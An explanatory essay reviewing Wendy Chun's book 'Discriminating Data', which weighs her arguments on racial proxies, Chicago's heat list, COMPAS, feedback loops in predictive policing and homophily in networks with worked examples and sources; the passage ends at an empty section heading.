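# Wendy Hui Kyong Chun's "Discriminating Data" and the politics of machine learning

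## Who Wendy Chun is, and why she says ignoring race does not end racism

Wendy Hui Kyong Chun is a Canadian scholar of digital media. She studied systems design engineering and English literature at the University of Waterloo and earned a doctorate in English at Princeton. According to Brown University's Cogut Institute for the Humanities, she was professor and chair of modern culture and media at Brown until she moved to Simon Fraser University, in British Columbia, in 2018. She holds a research chair in new media there and is the founding director of the Digital Democracies Institute, which works on online misinformation and hate speech. Her earlier books are *Control and Freedom* (2006), on how the internet's promise of freedom became entangled with control, *Programmed Visions* (2011), on software, and *Updating to Remain the Same* (2016), on digital habits.

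In *Discriminating Data* (2021), Chun examines machine learning, the technique by which computers extract patterns from past examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. She argues that prejudice is present in the procedures and logic of these systems as well as in their data. The book's four long chapters cover correlation and its roots in eugenics, the principle that similar people form ties, authenticity online, and the recognition of both faces and political identities. Shorter interludes between the chapters range from the film *The Matrix* to climate modelling. Alex Barnett, a computational mathematician, contributed five handwritten, chalkboard-style lessons on the statistics behind the argument. In a review, Bea Wohl admires the book's range but would not give it to a beginner.

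Chun opens with a five-step programme. She wants critics to show how ignoring differences has made discrimination worse and still does, and to question the default assumptions built into algorithms and data structures. Third, they should work out when, why and how predictions succeed. Fourth, they should use existing AI systems to diagnose past discrimination, treating discriminatory predictions as evidence of it. Finally, they should draw on the history of desegregation to design different algorithms and different ways of checking them.

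### Training data, ground truth and proxies

Suppose a company wants software to rank job applicants. It collects old applications and the decisions its recruiters made on them. These examples are the training data. The recorded decisions, "hired" or "rejected", are the ground truth, meaning the labels that engineers treat as correct when they train and test the software. A high test score means that the software agrees with the old recruiters, whether or not they chose well. Amazon built such a tool from its own past hiring and later scrapped it. Chun reports that the tool favoured men over women with comparable résumés.

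A proxy is a recorded feature that stands in for an unrecorded one. Postcodes are the usual example for race. If a city has two districts of equal size, one 90 per cent Black and the other 90 per cent white, anyone who guesses a resident's race from the postcode will be right nine times in ten. If both districts were half Black and half white, the guess would be right only half the time. How accurately a postcode predicts race depends on how segregated the city is.

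### The case against hopeful ignorance

Chun criticizes what she calls hopeful ignorance, the belief that people discriminate because they see differences, so a machine that cannot detect race, sex or age will be fair. She finds this belief in the early promotion of the internet. In 1996 John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, promised an online world that all could enter without prejudice based on race or birth. Around the same time, James Davidson and William Rees-Mogg predicted in *The Sovereign Individual* that online business would have "utterly color-blind anonymity" because people would not see each other. Chun points out that the two writers also disparaged Black Americans as "sociopathic". She argues that announcing that race no longer matters makes it easier to blame people for whatever inequality is left.

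In *Big Bro*, his review of the book, Alexander Galloway reads this as an attack on a respectable liberal tradition. He cites John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. The comparison is rather loose, because Rawls's choosers know how societies work in general and lack only the knowledge of who they will be. An engineer who deletes the race column from a table can no longer see how outcomes differ by race.

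The same argument applies to software. American law restricts the use of race as a predictor, so designers leave it out. But their data still include postcodes, arrests, schooling and employment, which correlate strongly with race because of segregation. If the labels also vary with race, because police arrested one group more often or employers rejected it more often, a system trained to match those labels will give weight to the columns that stand in for race, even if nobody intends it. Deleting the race column therefore hides the unequal treatment but leaves most of it in place.

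Chun's argument depends largely on the premise that labels, the recorded outcomes, vary with race. If they didn't, a proxy for race would be useless to the system and leaving race out would do no harm. The people who made the records may have been biased, or the thing recorded, such as violence or unpaid debt, may really be more common in one group because of how that group has fared in the past. Chun's argument covers both cases, but they call for different remedies, because biased records make predictions wrong about people, while real differences can make predictions accurate about an unjust world.

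Chun also makes the stronger claim that ignoring race "amplifies" racism. The premises show only that the disparity persists, so this claim has to be checked case by case. Her main case is a police list in Chicago.

### Chicago's "heat list"

In 2013 the Chicago Police Department drew up a Strategic Subjects List, soon known as the heat list, of people it judged most likely to shoot someone or be shot. Chun says the list had 420 names, which matches the round figure in the *Chicago Tribune*'s *Chicago Police Using 'Heat List' to Prevent Violence* (2013). The exact number was 426, according to *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation by researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute.

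The idea drew heavily on the work of the sociologist Andrew Papachristos, who had found that homicide victims on Chicago's West Side had often been arrested with other victims. The first version of the model used only two numbers per person: how many people arrested with him later died by homicide, and how many victims had been arrested with somebody who had been arrested with him. The modellers counted these links over five years and gave recent ones more weight, so Chun is mistaken about this version when she writes that a tie counted regardless of when the arrest took place. Police staff then reviewed the scores and used their own judgement to settle the final list.

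Race was not among the inputs, but the share of Black people at each stage helps show where it came in. *Filter*'s *The Lessons of Chicago's Disastrous "Crime Prediction" Experiment* gives the figures for the city as a whole and for a later version of the list, and Saunders and colleagues give those for the 2013 pilot.

| Group | Share Black | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago's population | 30.1% | *Filter* |
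| Arrests by Chicago police, 2016 | 72.5% | *Filter* |
| Arrestees linked to a homicide victim but not listed, 2013 | 77.5% | Saunders and colleagues |
| People on the 2013 list | 77% | Saunders and colleagues |
| People with the highest score in a later version | 85% | *Filter* |

The rows cover different years and one counts arrests instead of people, so small differences mean little. Still, by far the largest jump comes between the population and the arrests, before any model ran. Choosing 426 people from the linked arrestees added nothing to it. This is good support for Chun's claim that race does not need its own column in the data, but poor support for "amplifies", at least in 2013. The 85 per cent in the later version looks more like amplification. We also cannot tell from the arrest figures how much of the jump came from the way police worked and how much from where the violence was.

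Chun's example is Robert McDaniel, who was 22 when a police commander visited his home in the Austin district. He had several arrests on minor charges and a single misdemeanour conviction. The *Tribune* concluded that he was probably on the list because a childhood friend, once arrested with him over marijuana, had died in a shooting the year before. The commander warned him that he could end up the same way, and a criminal justice specialist who came with her offered social services. McDaniel worried that neighbours who saw the visit would take him for an informer, and he seems to have been right. Matt Stroud's *Heat Listed* (2021) tells the later story, and Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice* attributes the two shootings that wounded McDaniel to the reputation the police visits gave him.

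One case cannot show what the list did on average, and the *Tribune* also reported a contrary case. Jacobi Herring, 21, also had only a handful of arrests and was also on the list. A gunman killed him that August. The links did help identify people in danger. Within a year, 0.7 per cent of the listed people had died by homicide, against 0.003 per cent of Chicagoans with no criminal record. But they were of little use for preventing deaths, since only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year had been on the list.

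Chun reports that homicides did not fall and that listed people became nearly three times more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Both statements match the study, with some qualifications. Monthly homicides dropped by about four when the list was introduced, but Saunders and colleagues found drops at least as large when they reran the analysis with false starting dates in the preceding six months, so the decline was already under way. The arrest figure is 2.88 times, from a comparison of listed people with similar people who were not listed. It is based on nine arrests in one group and five in the other, so two or three arrests more or fewer would have changed the ratio considerably.

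The extra arrests can be interpreted in more than one way. Police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked through the list for suspects. The researchers allow that this may have helped police catch more of the people responsible, a possibility Chun does not raise. She suggests instead that the programme may have provoked violence. The researchers found no convincing evidence of that but could not rule it out, partly because the date of the shooting was on file for only five of the nine arrests.

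The pilot also may not have tested much. District commanders received the names with almost no guidance on what to do about them, and the list never came up in more than two-thirds of the presentations that the researchers watched at command meetings. Formal warning visits like McDaniel's took place in only one of 22 districts. Fortune (2016) reported that John Hollywood, one of the three researchers, blamed the execution more than the idea of predictive policing. That is a fair reading of such a limited pilot, but it does not address Chun's point about proxies, which concerns who gets onto such a list.

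On that point, the later versions are more damaging than the one Chun describes. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) says the department went on to score everybody it had arrested in the previous four years, 399,412 people by July 2018. Somebody arrested for speeding could receive a score, but somebody with a gunshot wound and no arrest could not, because only arrestees had an identification number. The models also counted arrests that led to no charge or ended in acquittal, and so used arrests as a proxy for crimes. The department closed the programme on 1 November 2019.

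### The dispute over COMPAS

Chun's other criminal justice example is COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation which, according to Chun, showed that the program took race into account through proxies. The program used the histories of a defendant's friends and family, and an official's answer to whether the defendant was a suspected gang member. Some data scientists objected that age and "dirty data", meaning faulty or skewed records, explained the scores better than proxies for race did. Chun replies that police watch some areas too closely and others too little, so age at first arrest and dirty data are "arguably proxies for racism, if not race".

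The distinction between race and racism is useful because a variable can reflect the effects of unfair policing even if it is a poor predictor of a person's race. But whenever a variable differs between Black and white defendants, one can reply that racism caused the difference, so no finding about COMPAS could count against the claim.

Chun's argument can be tested by looking at particular variables. She reports that her critics pointed to age, but her reply is about age at first arrest, which is a different variable. Police have no effect on a defendant's current age, and Saunders and colleagues cite older research in which offending drops steeply with age whatever a person's other risk factors. If the scores depend mostly on current age, her reply fails for that part of them. Her argument is more promising for age at first arrest, which police help determine. It predicts that young people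 in heavily policed areas enter the records earlier than others who behave the same way. It also predicts that an early arrest is a weaker sign of later violence in those areas than elsewhere, because more of the early arrests there were for trivial things.

Arrest records cannot settle either question, because the records themselves are in doubt. Upturn, a research group that has criticised the heat list, suggests using surveys of crime victims and medical records of gunshot wounds to test whether such lists work. Those sources would help here too. If early arrests matched that independent evidence equally well in every kind of neighbourhood, Chun's reply would be harder to defend.

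"Dirty data" needs the same treatment. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General found records of crimes dated after the offender's death, and of people with more weapons incidents in four years than in ten. Mistakes like these may affect everyone alike, in which case they are a proxy only for poor bookkeeping. But if police arrest one group on weaker grounds, counting arrests without convictions consistently raises that group's scores. Chun's reply is plausible for errors that push scores in one direction, but unsupported for the rest.

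### Why adding race is no cure either

Chun also argues that putting race in does not fix the problem of leaving it out, and she uses facial recognition to explain why. In 2009 a Black shop worker named Desi Cryer posted a video in which a Hewlett-Packard webcam detected his white colleague's face but not his own. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial-style face analysis had trouble identifying the gender of darker-skinned people. Chun blames the training data, which drew heavily on Hollywood celebrities and university students. The pattern is older than computing, since film manufacturers used to calibrate colour with reference pictures of white women.

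Collecting more varied faces is probably the right fix for a camera that cannot find its owner, but in police identification the harm comes from false matches. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, ran photographs of the sitting members of Congress through Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching program. It wrongly identified 28 of them as criminals, including the civil rights leader John Lewis. Members of visible minorities made up 20 per cent of Congress but 39 per cent of the false matches, so a minority member was about two and a half times as likely as a white colleague to be wrongly matched. Roughly 11 of the 28 were minority members, where an even spread would have given five or six. A gap that size is unlikely to be luck, but it describes one product in 2018 and does not establish the error rates of systems in use now.

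Chun's objection would stand even if engineers removed the gap entirely, since "programs that better recognize black faces will not solve the problem of discriminatory policing". If police search for Black suspects more often, or search a database of arrest photographs in which Black people are over-represented, then even with a perfectly accurate program they will give Black people the same unequal attention, only with fewer mistakes. Better software would still spare some people the harm of being wrongly matched to a crime, and Chun passes over this benefit rather quickly.

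Galloway points out that Chun faults technology companies both for ignoring difference and for sorting people by it in fine detail, while she hopes for a life lived "in difference". He asks how to tell the good kind of difference from the bad. The answer depends partly on what the category is used for. Chicago's police could have left race out of the scores and still recorded it, to see which groups the scores affected. Chun's fourth step requires such records, because nobody can read a prediction as evidence of past discrimination without knowing the race or sex of the people it concerns. Her case against hopeful ignorance is most convincing as a case for keeping these records. It is much less helpful for deciding whether a system should use race in making the decision.

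## Correlation: how prediction from past data can repeat the past

A postcode can stand in for race only because the two vary together. Correlation is the standard measure of how closely two quantities do this, and Chun devotes the first chapter of *Discriminating Data* to it. Her argument about who invented correlation is weaker than her argument about how engineers test predictions based on it.

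### Correlation and regression

Take the heights of fathers and their grown sons. For each pair, write down how far the father is from the average father and how far the son is from the average son, and multiply the two numbers. The average of these products is the covariance. It comes out positive if tall fathers tend to have tall sons, but its size depends on whether one measures in inches or centimetres. To get rid of the units, divide it by the product of the two standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a value from its average). The result is the correlation coefficient:

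r = cov(x, y) / (s_x × s_y)

It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relationship.

Linear regression uses the same information to make predictions. It draws a straight line through the points using least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. The slope of the line is r times the sons' standard deviation divided by the fathers'. If heights vary equally in both generations and r is 0.5, the line predicts that a father 10 centimetres above average will have a son 5 centimetres above average.

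Neither calculation shows why the two quantities move together. Chun adds that some correlations in big data mean nothing. She cites the computer scientists Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo, who showed that very large databases must contain spurious correlations simply because of their size.

### Galton, Pearson and Fisher

Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist, worked out regression and correlation while studying heredity. He also founded eugenics, the programme of improving a population by controlling who has children. According to Literary Hub's *From Eugenics to Targeted Advertising*, he wanted to know why the children of tall parents tend to be shorter than their parents. He found that the children's heights moved back towards the average in proportion to how far their parents' heights were from it. This meant that exceptional people tend to have less exceptional children, which the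 mathematician Aubrey Clayton, in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics*, calls an obstacle to Galton's aims.

Karl Pearson, of University College London, gave correlation much of its mathematical form. In 1901 he also published principal component analysis, which reduces many overlapping measurements to a few independent patterns. In Nautilus' *How Eugenics Shaped Statistics*, Clayton describes how Pearson used such tools. In 1904 Pearson compared about 4,000 pairs of siblings and found them roughly as alike in traits such as assertiveness as in eye colour. He concluded that people inherit both to the same degree, and that no education could create intelligence: "You must breed it." These conclusions don't follow, because siblings share a home as well as parents, and the correlation coefficient is the same whichever of the two made them alike.

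Ronald Fisher developed linear discriminant analysis, which takes two groups whose members are already labelled and finds the weighted sum of measurements that best separates them. The best sum is the one that puts the group averages furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. Chun stresses that Fisher built the method to tell races and species apart. His best-known demonstration, published in the *Annals of Eugenics* in 1936, sorted iris flowers by their petals and sepals. Fisher also supplied a statistical analysis for a pamphlet in favour of sterilising people with intellectual disabilities.

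Historians disagree about how far eugenics drove the mathematics. Clayton thinks the two were inseparable. Magnello (1999), in *The Non-Correlation of Biometrics and Eugenics*, argues that in Pearson's case they were largely separate. Pearson ran two laboratories, one for biometrics and one for eugenics. In the first he developed statistics for measuring living things, and Magnello credits much of this work to the influence of the zoologist Raphael Weldon. Pearson took over the eugenics laboratory in 1907, reluctantly and as a favour to Galton, and its staff relied mainly on family pedigrees and on insurers' methods of comparing death rates. Magnello counts 49 papers by Pearson on eugenics, a small part of what he wrote.

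Magnello's evidence shows that correlation was not the eugenics laboratory's main tool. But the sibling study came out in *Biometrika*, the biometricians' own journal, three years before Pearson took over that laboratory. *Karl Pearson and the History of Eugenics at UCL* points to a paper from 1896 in which he recommended selective breeding on the basis of his work on regression. Magnello also describes a 1910 lecture in which he compared correlations of 0.43 to 0.65 between siblings' physical traits with correlations of 0.00 to 0.11 for pairs such as a father's wages and his child's weight, and declared that environment had less than a fifth of the influence of heredity. She thinks he put too much weight on his statistics there. So Chun's history is right about the men but slightly oversimplifies what each method was for.

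### What the history proves

Chun sees several similarities between eugenics and today's data analytics. Both treat correlation as prediction, watch poor people especially closely, use the world as a laboratory, and present segregation as the kindest answer to inequality. She also lists differences. Eugenicists wanted to improve a whole nation, while data analysts work on individuals and their network "neighbourhoods", and the dream is now of escape. Eugenicists also hoped to make similar people breed with each other, whereas network analysts assume that similar people seek each other out, a principle called homophily.

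Some of these likenesses are too general to mean much, since epidemiologists also collect data on poor people and look for correlations. In the book's introduction, *How to Destroy the World, One Solution at a Time*, Chun also says that both fields tie the future to supposedly unchanging biological attributes. This claim fits one of her cases, Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that profiled voters with a five-factor model of personality, some of whose proponents held that the traits have only biological bases. The claim fits patrol software poorly, because that software extrapolates from where police have recorded crimes.

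Even a perfect likeness would not make the methods unsound. Chun writes that British eugenicists developed linear regression, which is true of the name and of its use in heredity, but the fitting procedure, least squares, is older. Adrien-Marie Legendre published it in 1805 and Carl Friedrich Gauss in 1809, both in works on the orbits of heavenly bodies, and Galton was not born until 1822. The methods are also mathematically valid whatever their origin, as a textbook chapter, *The Eugenics History of Statistics*, points out. Chun's own writing has a better example of a method that works despite its inventor's eugenics. In *On Patterns and Proxies, or the Perils of Reconstructing the Unknown* (2018), she defends the climate scientist Michael Mann's graph of past temperatures, which he built with Pearson's principal component analysis.

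Chun can accept all this. She says she does not condemn the tools as inherently eugenicist, and that their history matters "not because it predisposes all uses of correlation towards eugenics" but because correlation, when it works, makes the future coincide with a selected past. Elsewhere in the chapter she writes, less carefully, that correlation contains "the seeds of manipulation, segregation" and worse. Only the careful version survives the objection. The history is still useful as a warning, because Pearson treated a likeness that upbringing might have produced as a fact of nature, and a judge who treats a risk score as a fact about a defendant can make the same mistake. *(Disrupting) Continuities between Eugenics and Statistics* goes further and calls the history crucial for understanding injustice in data-driven decisions today. That seems too strong, because people can see what goes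 wrong when police train software on their own records without having heard of Galton.

### Testing a model on the past it learned from

Engineers usually train a model on part of the records, perhaps 80 per cent, and test its predictions against the rest. This is a good way to catch spurious correlations, since a fluke in one part is unlikely to recur in the other. But if the people who kept the records made the same mistake throughout, it will be in both parts, and a model that reproduces it will get a high score.

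Chun's stronger point is that if the recorded past is racist and sexist, testing predictions against it will confirm only racist and sexist predictions. "Only" is a slight exaggeration, since a fairer model might still pass with a lower score. She writes that Cambridge Analytica's modellers tested their predictions against a "meticulously pruned past". In a 2021 talk reported by Simon Fraser University, she said that for machine learning "truth equals consistency, therefore the future equals the past".

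In an invented example, two districts each have 100 offences a year. The police have six patrol cars and, for a reason since forgotten, keep four in the first district and two in the second. Each crew records 15 per cent of the offences in its district, so the files show 60 offences in the first district and 30 in the second. Engineers train a model on a random half of the files, and it rates the first district twice as risky. The other half has the same two-to-one ratio, so the model passes its test. Based on its ratings, the police again send four cars to the first district and two to the second, and the next year's files again show 60 offences in the first and 30 in the second.

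Chun's slogan "ground truth = deep fake" misses the problem with those files. Every record in them is true, but the police recorded more of what happened in the place where they had more cars.

In this version the loop preserves the old imbalance without increasing it. If the police chief instead sent all six cars to the riskier district, next year's files would show 90 offences there and none in the other. The table keeps the original rule, which assigns patrols by each district's share of the records, and always starts with four cars in one district and two in the other. It varies the number of offences and adds offences reported by residents, which do not depend on patrols.

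| Offences (first, second district) | Reported by residents | First district's share of offences | Its eventual share of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | none | 50% | 67% |
| 100, 120 | none | 45% | close to 0% |
| 100, 100 | 30, 30 | 50% | 50% |
| 100, 120 | 30, 36 | 45% | 39% |
| 100, 100 | 40, 20 | 50% | 67% |

When the second district has 120 offences and nobody reports any, the ratio of its patrols to the first district's grows by a fifth every year. After 20 years it has about 95 per cent of the patrols, although it never had more than 55 per cent of the crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, 2017) proves with a mathematical model why such loops occur, and finds that residents' reports weaken them without removing them. In the table's example with reports, the second district has 55 per cent of the crime but still gets 61 per cent of the patrols.

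Ensign also shows that changing the inputs can stop the loop and let the system learn the true crime rate. In the original example, dividing each district's records by its number of cars is enough, since 60/4 and 30/2 both equal 15. So data from a skewed past don't have to produce a skewed prediction, as long as someone recorded where the cars were. Chun's claim in the 2021 talk that these programs "close the future" is therefore too sweeping.

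### Does retraining lock in the past?

Computer scientists call a prediction performative when it can change what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a recommended driving route that becomes congested because so many drivers take it. The patrol forecast changes the records of offences but not necessarily the offences themselves, which makes the effect harder to notice.

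Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the best reason to doubt that such loops always lock in the past. The simplest version of the argument splits the expected outcome into two parts: a signal s that does not depend on the model, and an effect of the model's own latest predictions f_t, with strength β. Engineers retrain the model on fresh data again and again, with a penalty δ that discourages large predictions. Each round then gives

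f_{t+1} = (s + β f_t) / (1 + δ)

As long as β is smaller in absolute value than 1 + δ, the influence of the starting point shrinks every round, and the predictions settle at s / (1 + δ − β), which is proportional to the signal. Engineers choose δ, so they can make it large enough to meet this condition for any β.

The patrol example follows the same pattern even without a penalty. When residents report 30 offences in each district, the first district's new share of patrols is 0.2 plus 0.6 times its old share. The share falls from 67 per cent to 60, then 56, then 54, approaching 50. Without reports, the new share equals the old one, because nothing else in the data would change it.

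Hardt's result is reassuring about feedback, but the stable signal can still be wrong. Suppose crime is equal in the two districts, but residents report 40 offences in the first and only 20 in the second, perhaps because people in the second trust the police less. The patrols then stay at two to one permanently. The result also loses its simple form if feedback is stronger for some cases, because the predictions for those cases end up inflated. And the proof assumes that no type of case ever drops out of the data, which stops being true once the police no longer patrol a district.

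In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. They found feedback loops both in predictive software and in the older practice of sending officers to known hot spots. The software was fairer and more accurate than hot-spot policing over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster. In some runs the loop sent extra officers to white neighbourhoods, so feedback may not always work against the same group.

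Semsar and colleagues also review earlier studies. Lum and Isaac's 2016 simulation, based on drug crime in Oakland, sent police to poor and minority neighbourhoods. In Akpinar and colleagues' model of Bogotá, the software predicted too few hot spots in districts whose residents report less crime. Chapman and colleagues scattered invented crimes at random and sent police to the ten top-ranked areas. Hot spots appeared within 48 simulated days, but none formed when they removed the feedback.

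In a randomised trial of real patrols in Los Angeles, however, Brantingham and colleagues found no significant racial differences in arrests between days when software chose the hot spots and days when human analysts did. But the analysts may have had the same biases as the software, and the trial did not examine the effect of long-term use. So far, the evidence for runaway loops comes much more from mathematics and simulation than from field measurements.

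### Predictions as warnings

Chun wants people to treat predictive models as they treat climate models, not abandon them. When a trustworthy climate model predicts two degrees of warming, she writes, "we seek to fix the world, not the model", and the forecast is meant to help prevent that warming. Wohl finds the book hopeful for this reason.

Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is one of Chun's examples. The tool preferred men, which, read as a forecast, suggests that Amazon would keep passing over equally good women if it went on hiring as before. Scrapping the tool protected applicants from the software but did not address the hiring practices that had shaped it. Chun would keep the tool's output as evidence of past bias.

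The strength of this evidence depends on how engineers trained the tool. Suppose 900 men and 100 women, all equally qualified, apply for jobs, and recruiters hire a tenth of each group, 90 men and 10 women. A program that scores résumés by their resemblance to those of past hires will probably favour men, although the recruiters treated both sexes alike. If the program also learns from the rejected résumés, the data give it no basis for favouring men, because both sexes had the same chance of being hired. An investigator therefore has to know which résumés engineers used to train the program before accusing the recruiters, and should compare how often the recruiters hired men and women with similar résumés. The program can still help by picking out the details worth checking from thousands of résumés.

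Chun sometimes reads too much into an output. She says that Rekognition's false match of John Lewis sheds light on how the American legal system criminalised lawful civil rights protesters. But the program compared only faces, so Lewis's history as a protester played no part in the match.

The climate analogy also has limits. In her 2018 essay, Chun separates reconstructions of past temperatures, such as Mann's, from the general circulation models that make forecasts. Those models represent physical processes, so a researcher can lower emissions in the model and see how much warming that prevents. A hiring model built on correlations cannot show what would happen if the company changed its interviews. Mann's statistical reconstruction is closer to machine learning, but he could check it against independent measurements. He calibrated tree rings, ice cores and other traces against temperatures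 measured between 1902 and 1980, then tested the results on earlier measurements. Amazon had only its recruiters' past decisions and no independent measure of merit.

Unlike a climate forecast, which doesn't heat the planet, a patrol forecast affects where police go and therefore what they record the next year. To use such a forecast as a warning, the police would have to stop using it to direct patrols, which is usually why they bought the software.

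## Homophily and recognition: how networks sort people into groups

Chun traces the way social media software groups people to homophily, the principle that similar people tend to form ties. The second chapter of *Discriminating Data* covers the history of this principle. The last two chapters cover how platforms get people to reveal which group they belong to and what political movements do with the groups.

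### The 1954 housing study

The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton introduced the word "homophily" in a 1954 essay, "Friendship as Social Process". They used a 1940s Columbia University survey of two American housing projects. Craftown, in New Jersey, housed about 700 white families. Hilltown was the code name for Addison Terrace in Pittsburgh, which had about 800 families, half of them Black and half white. Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan (2021) explain in *Living In/difference, or How to Imagine Ambi-valent Networks* that the Black and white families lived in separate buildings, except for one building where they had separate floors.

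Interviewers asked a member of almost every household more than a hundred questions, and Lazarsfeld and Merton's argument about values rests on three of them. Residents named their three closest friends, wherever those friends lived. They also said whether Black and white people should live together in housing projects, and whether the two groups got along in this one. Lazarsfeld and Merton classed people who answered yes to both of the last two questions as liberals and people who answered no to both as illiberals. Ambivalents opposed mixed housing but said the two groups got along in this project. Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues (2019) report in *Homophily* that 34 per cent of the white residents were liberal, 45 per cent ambivalent and 21 per cent illiberal.

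Lazarsfeld and Merton then compared the number of friendships they found with the number expected by chance. White liberals had 43 per cent more liberal friends than expected and 53 per cent fewer illiberal ones. Illiberals had 30 per cent more illiberal friends and 39 per cent fewer liberal ones, while ambivalents showed no preference. Lazarsfeld and Merton called this tendency to befriend people with similar values "value homophily", as distinct from "status homophily", the tendency to befriend people of the same race, sex or class.

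These figures cover only white residents. About 88 per cent of Black residents were liberal, and according to the essay, too few of the others had friends in the project to allow a comparison.

### What the archive adds

The full report promised in the essay, *Patterns of Social Life* by Merton, Patricia Salter West and Marie Jahoda, was never published, but Chun and her co-workers found the manuscript and its tables in Merton's papers. The illiberals' 30 per cent turns out to mean 12 friendships where chance would give 9. Counts that average 9 commonly vary by about 3 in either direction, so luck could easily explain the difference. The essay described this result as not statistically significant, but gave the percentages without the counts. According to the manuscript, there were fewer than 15 friendships in each of three pairings: liberals naming illiberals, illiberals naming liberals,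 and illiberals naming one another.

Albrecht and colleagues point out that the discarded Black data included larger numbers, with 28 friendships of liberals with ambivalents and 22 of ambivalents with liberals. There was still a reason to leave the data out, since a group in which almost everybody agrees is a poor test of whether agreement leads to friendship. The researchers could have solved this problem by pooling all the residents, but the archive has no table that does so. The essay itself quotes a white liberal, "Mrs. Marsh", who had Black neighbours to dinner and told white neighbours who objected that her guests were better friends to her than the objectors were. That looks like value homophily across the racial line, which an analysis of white residents alone could not find.

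The finding that liberals preferred other liberals survives these criticisms, because the manuscript's warning about small numbers does not apply to it. But it describes only a small part of the residents' social life. Residents named 1,935 close friends, not counting spouses. More than half of these friends lived elsewhere, and the researchers mainly analysed about 650 of the friendships. Women accounted for 60 per cent of the respondents and 75 per cent of the friendships in the analysis, and they met most of their friends as neighbours or in the laundry. Since neighbours in the same building were nearly always of the same race, the racial separation among close friends must partly reflect who got which flat. A footnote in the essay mentions many looser relationships between Black and white residents.

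Albrecht and colleagues also map the residents' network, which looks much denser once they add spouses and outside friends. These maps are illustrations, not evidence, because the cards recording who was friends with whom are lost and a computer assigned the friendships at random.

Chun focuses on the ambivalents, the largest white group. Lazarsfeld had only one round of interviews, so he imagined how friendships would change and assumed that ambivalents would eventually have to become liberal or illiberal. Chun sees the same assumption in social media, which she thinks makes indifferent people take sides. The archive gives her some support. About 60 per cent of all respondents said that race relations had stayed the same since they moved in, and 30 per cent said they had improved. But Albrecht and colleagues overstate the indifference by counting 77 per cent as indifferent to living alongside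 the other race. That figure includes people who called it "tolerable", and people who tolerate their neighbours are not necessarily indifferent to them.

### Did network science turn the finding into a law?

The unpublished manuscript described homophily as "not a fixed tendency" and attributed it to social conditions that discourage a sense of community. Chun argues that network scientists dropped such qualifications and now treat homophily as a natural law that explains segregation. She cites a sentence from a standard textbook that describes racially homogeneous neighbourhoods as an effect of homophily without mentioning the mortgage rules that kept Black families out. In *Queerying Homophily* (Chun, 2018), she says that networks repeatedly enact what they are supposed only to describe.

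The economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation is a good example of what worries Chun. He scattered pennies and nickels over a grid and moved any coin that had too many of the other kind around it. Even a weak preference for similar neighbours produced marked segregation. Kurgan and colleagues object that the model turns institutional racism into innocent personal taste. The model shows that mild preferences are enough to segregate a city, but people who cite it to explain segregation in American cities often overlook that it doesn't show such preferences were the cause there.

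Chun's charge is less fair to her main target, the 2001 review article *Birds of a Feather* by McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook. *Birds of a Feather* opens with "Similarity breeds connection", but it then distinguishes baseline homophily, the similarity expected from who is available, from inbreeding homophily, any similarity beyond that. In a town that is 90 per cent white, people who pick friends at random will have mostly white friends. Even inbreeding homophily is not a measure of free choice in the review's account, because schools, workplaces and income also sort people, and the review lists prejudice as one cause of racial division. Albrecht and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that it attributes this division to personal choices based on love.

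Homophily would still be evident even if all the Hilltown data from Pittsburgh were wrong. McPherson and colleagues cite studies of schoolchildren from the 1920s and 1930s, as well as later work that found third-graders had two-thirds as many cross-race friendships as chance would produce, and middle schoolers had a tenth as many. Chun's history is useful for questioning what causes this pattern.

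Chun says that homophily "launders hate into love". When white families leave a street because Black families are moving in, a network map records only that white people have ties to other white people, and somebody can describe the pattern as fondness for one's own kind. She is right that the map hides the hostility, but it cannot prove hostility either, since a landlord's rules or a shared language could produce the same ties. To find the cause, a researcher has to look at who moved, when, and what stopped them from living elsewhere.

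### How a recommender system sorts its users

Suppose a user clicks on 60 per cent of the type A items he sees and 40 per cent of the type B items. A recommender system that always shows the item he is most likely to click will show him only A, and will get 60 clicks per 100 items. A system that shows 60 A items and 40 B items will get 36 clicks on A and 16 on B, or 52 in all. His tastes are the same in both cases, so whether he still sees B depends on whether the engineers will accept eight fewer clicks per 100 items.

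If the engineers set each week's mix by the previous week's clicks, the 36 and 16 clicks turn a 60/40 split into 69/31. The split becomes 77/23 the week after, and after seven weeks 96 per cent of the items are A. To keep the mix stable, they have to divide the clicks on each type by the number of items of that type shown, just as dividing crime records by the number of patrol cars stops the loop in predictive policing.

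A system uses homophily when it has too little data about a person and fills the gap with the behaviour of similar users, a method called collaborative filtering. In the interview *Polarization as the Technological Goal* (Chun and Solomun, 2023), Chun calls these similar users a person's "network neighborhood". She adds that such groups often overlap with race or sexuality, and mentions research in which liking the rap group Wu-Tang Clan supposedly marked a man as straight.

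The word "homophily" doesn't quite fit here, because it refers to ties between people, and two customers who get the same film recommendations may never have any contact. It fits Facebook's friend suggestions better, because these create ties. Facebook proposes friends of friends, which tends to reproduce existing separation. Kurgan and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which designers set how readily links form between people with different values. Even a mixed network becomes segregated when this setting is low, but it stays mixed when the setting is high.

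### Authenticity and recognition

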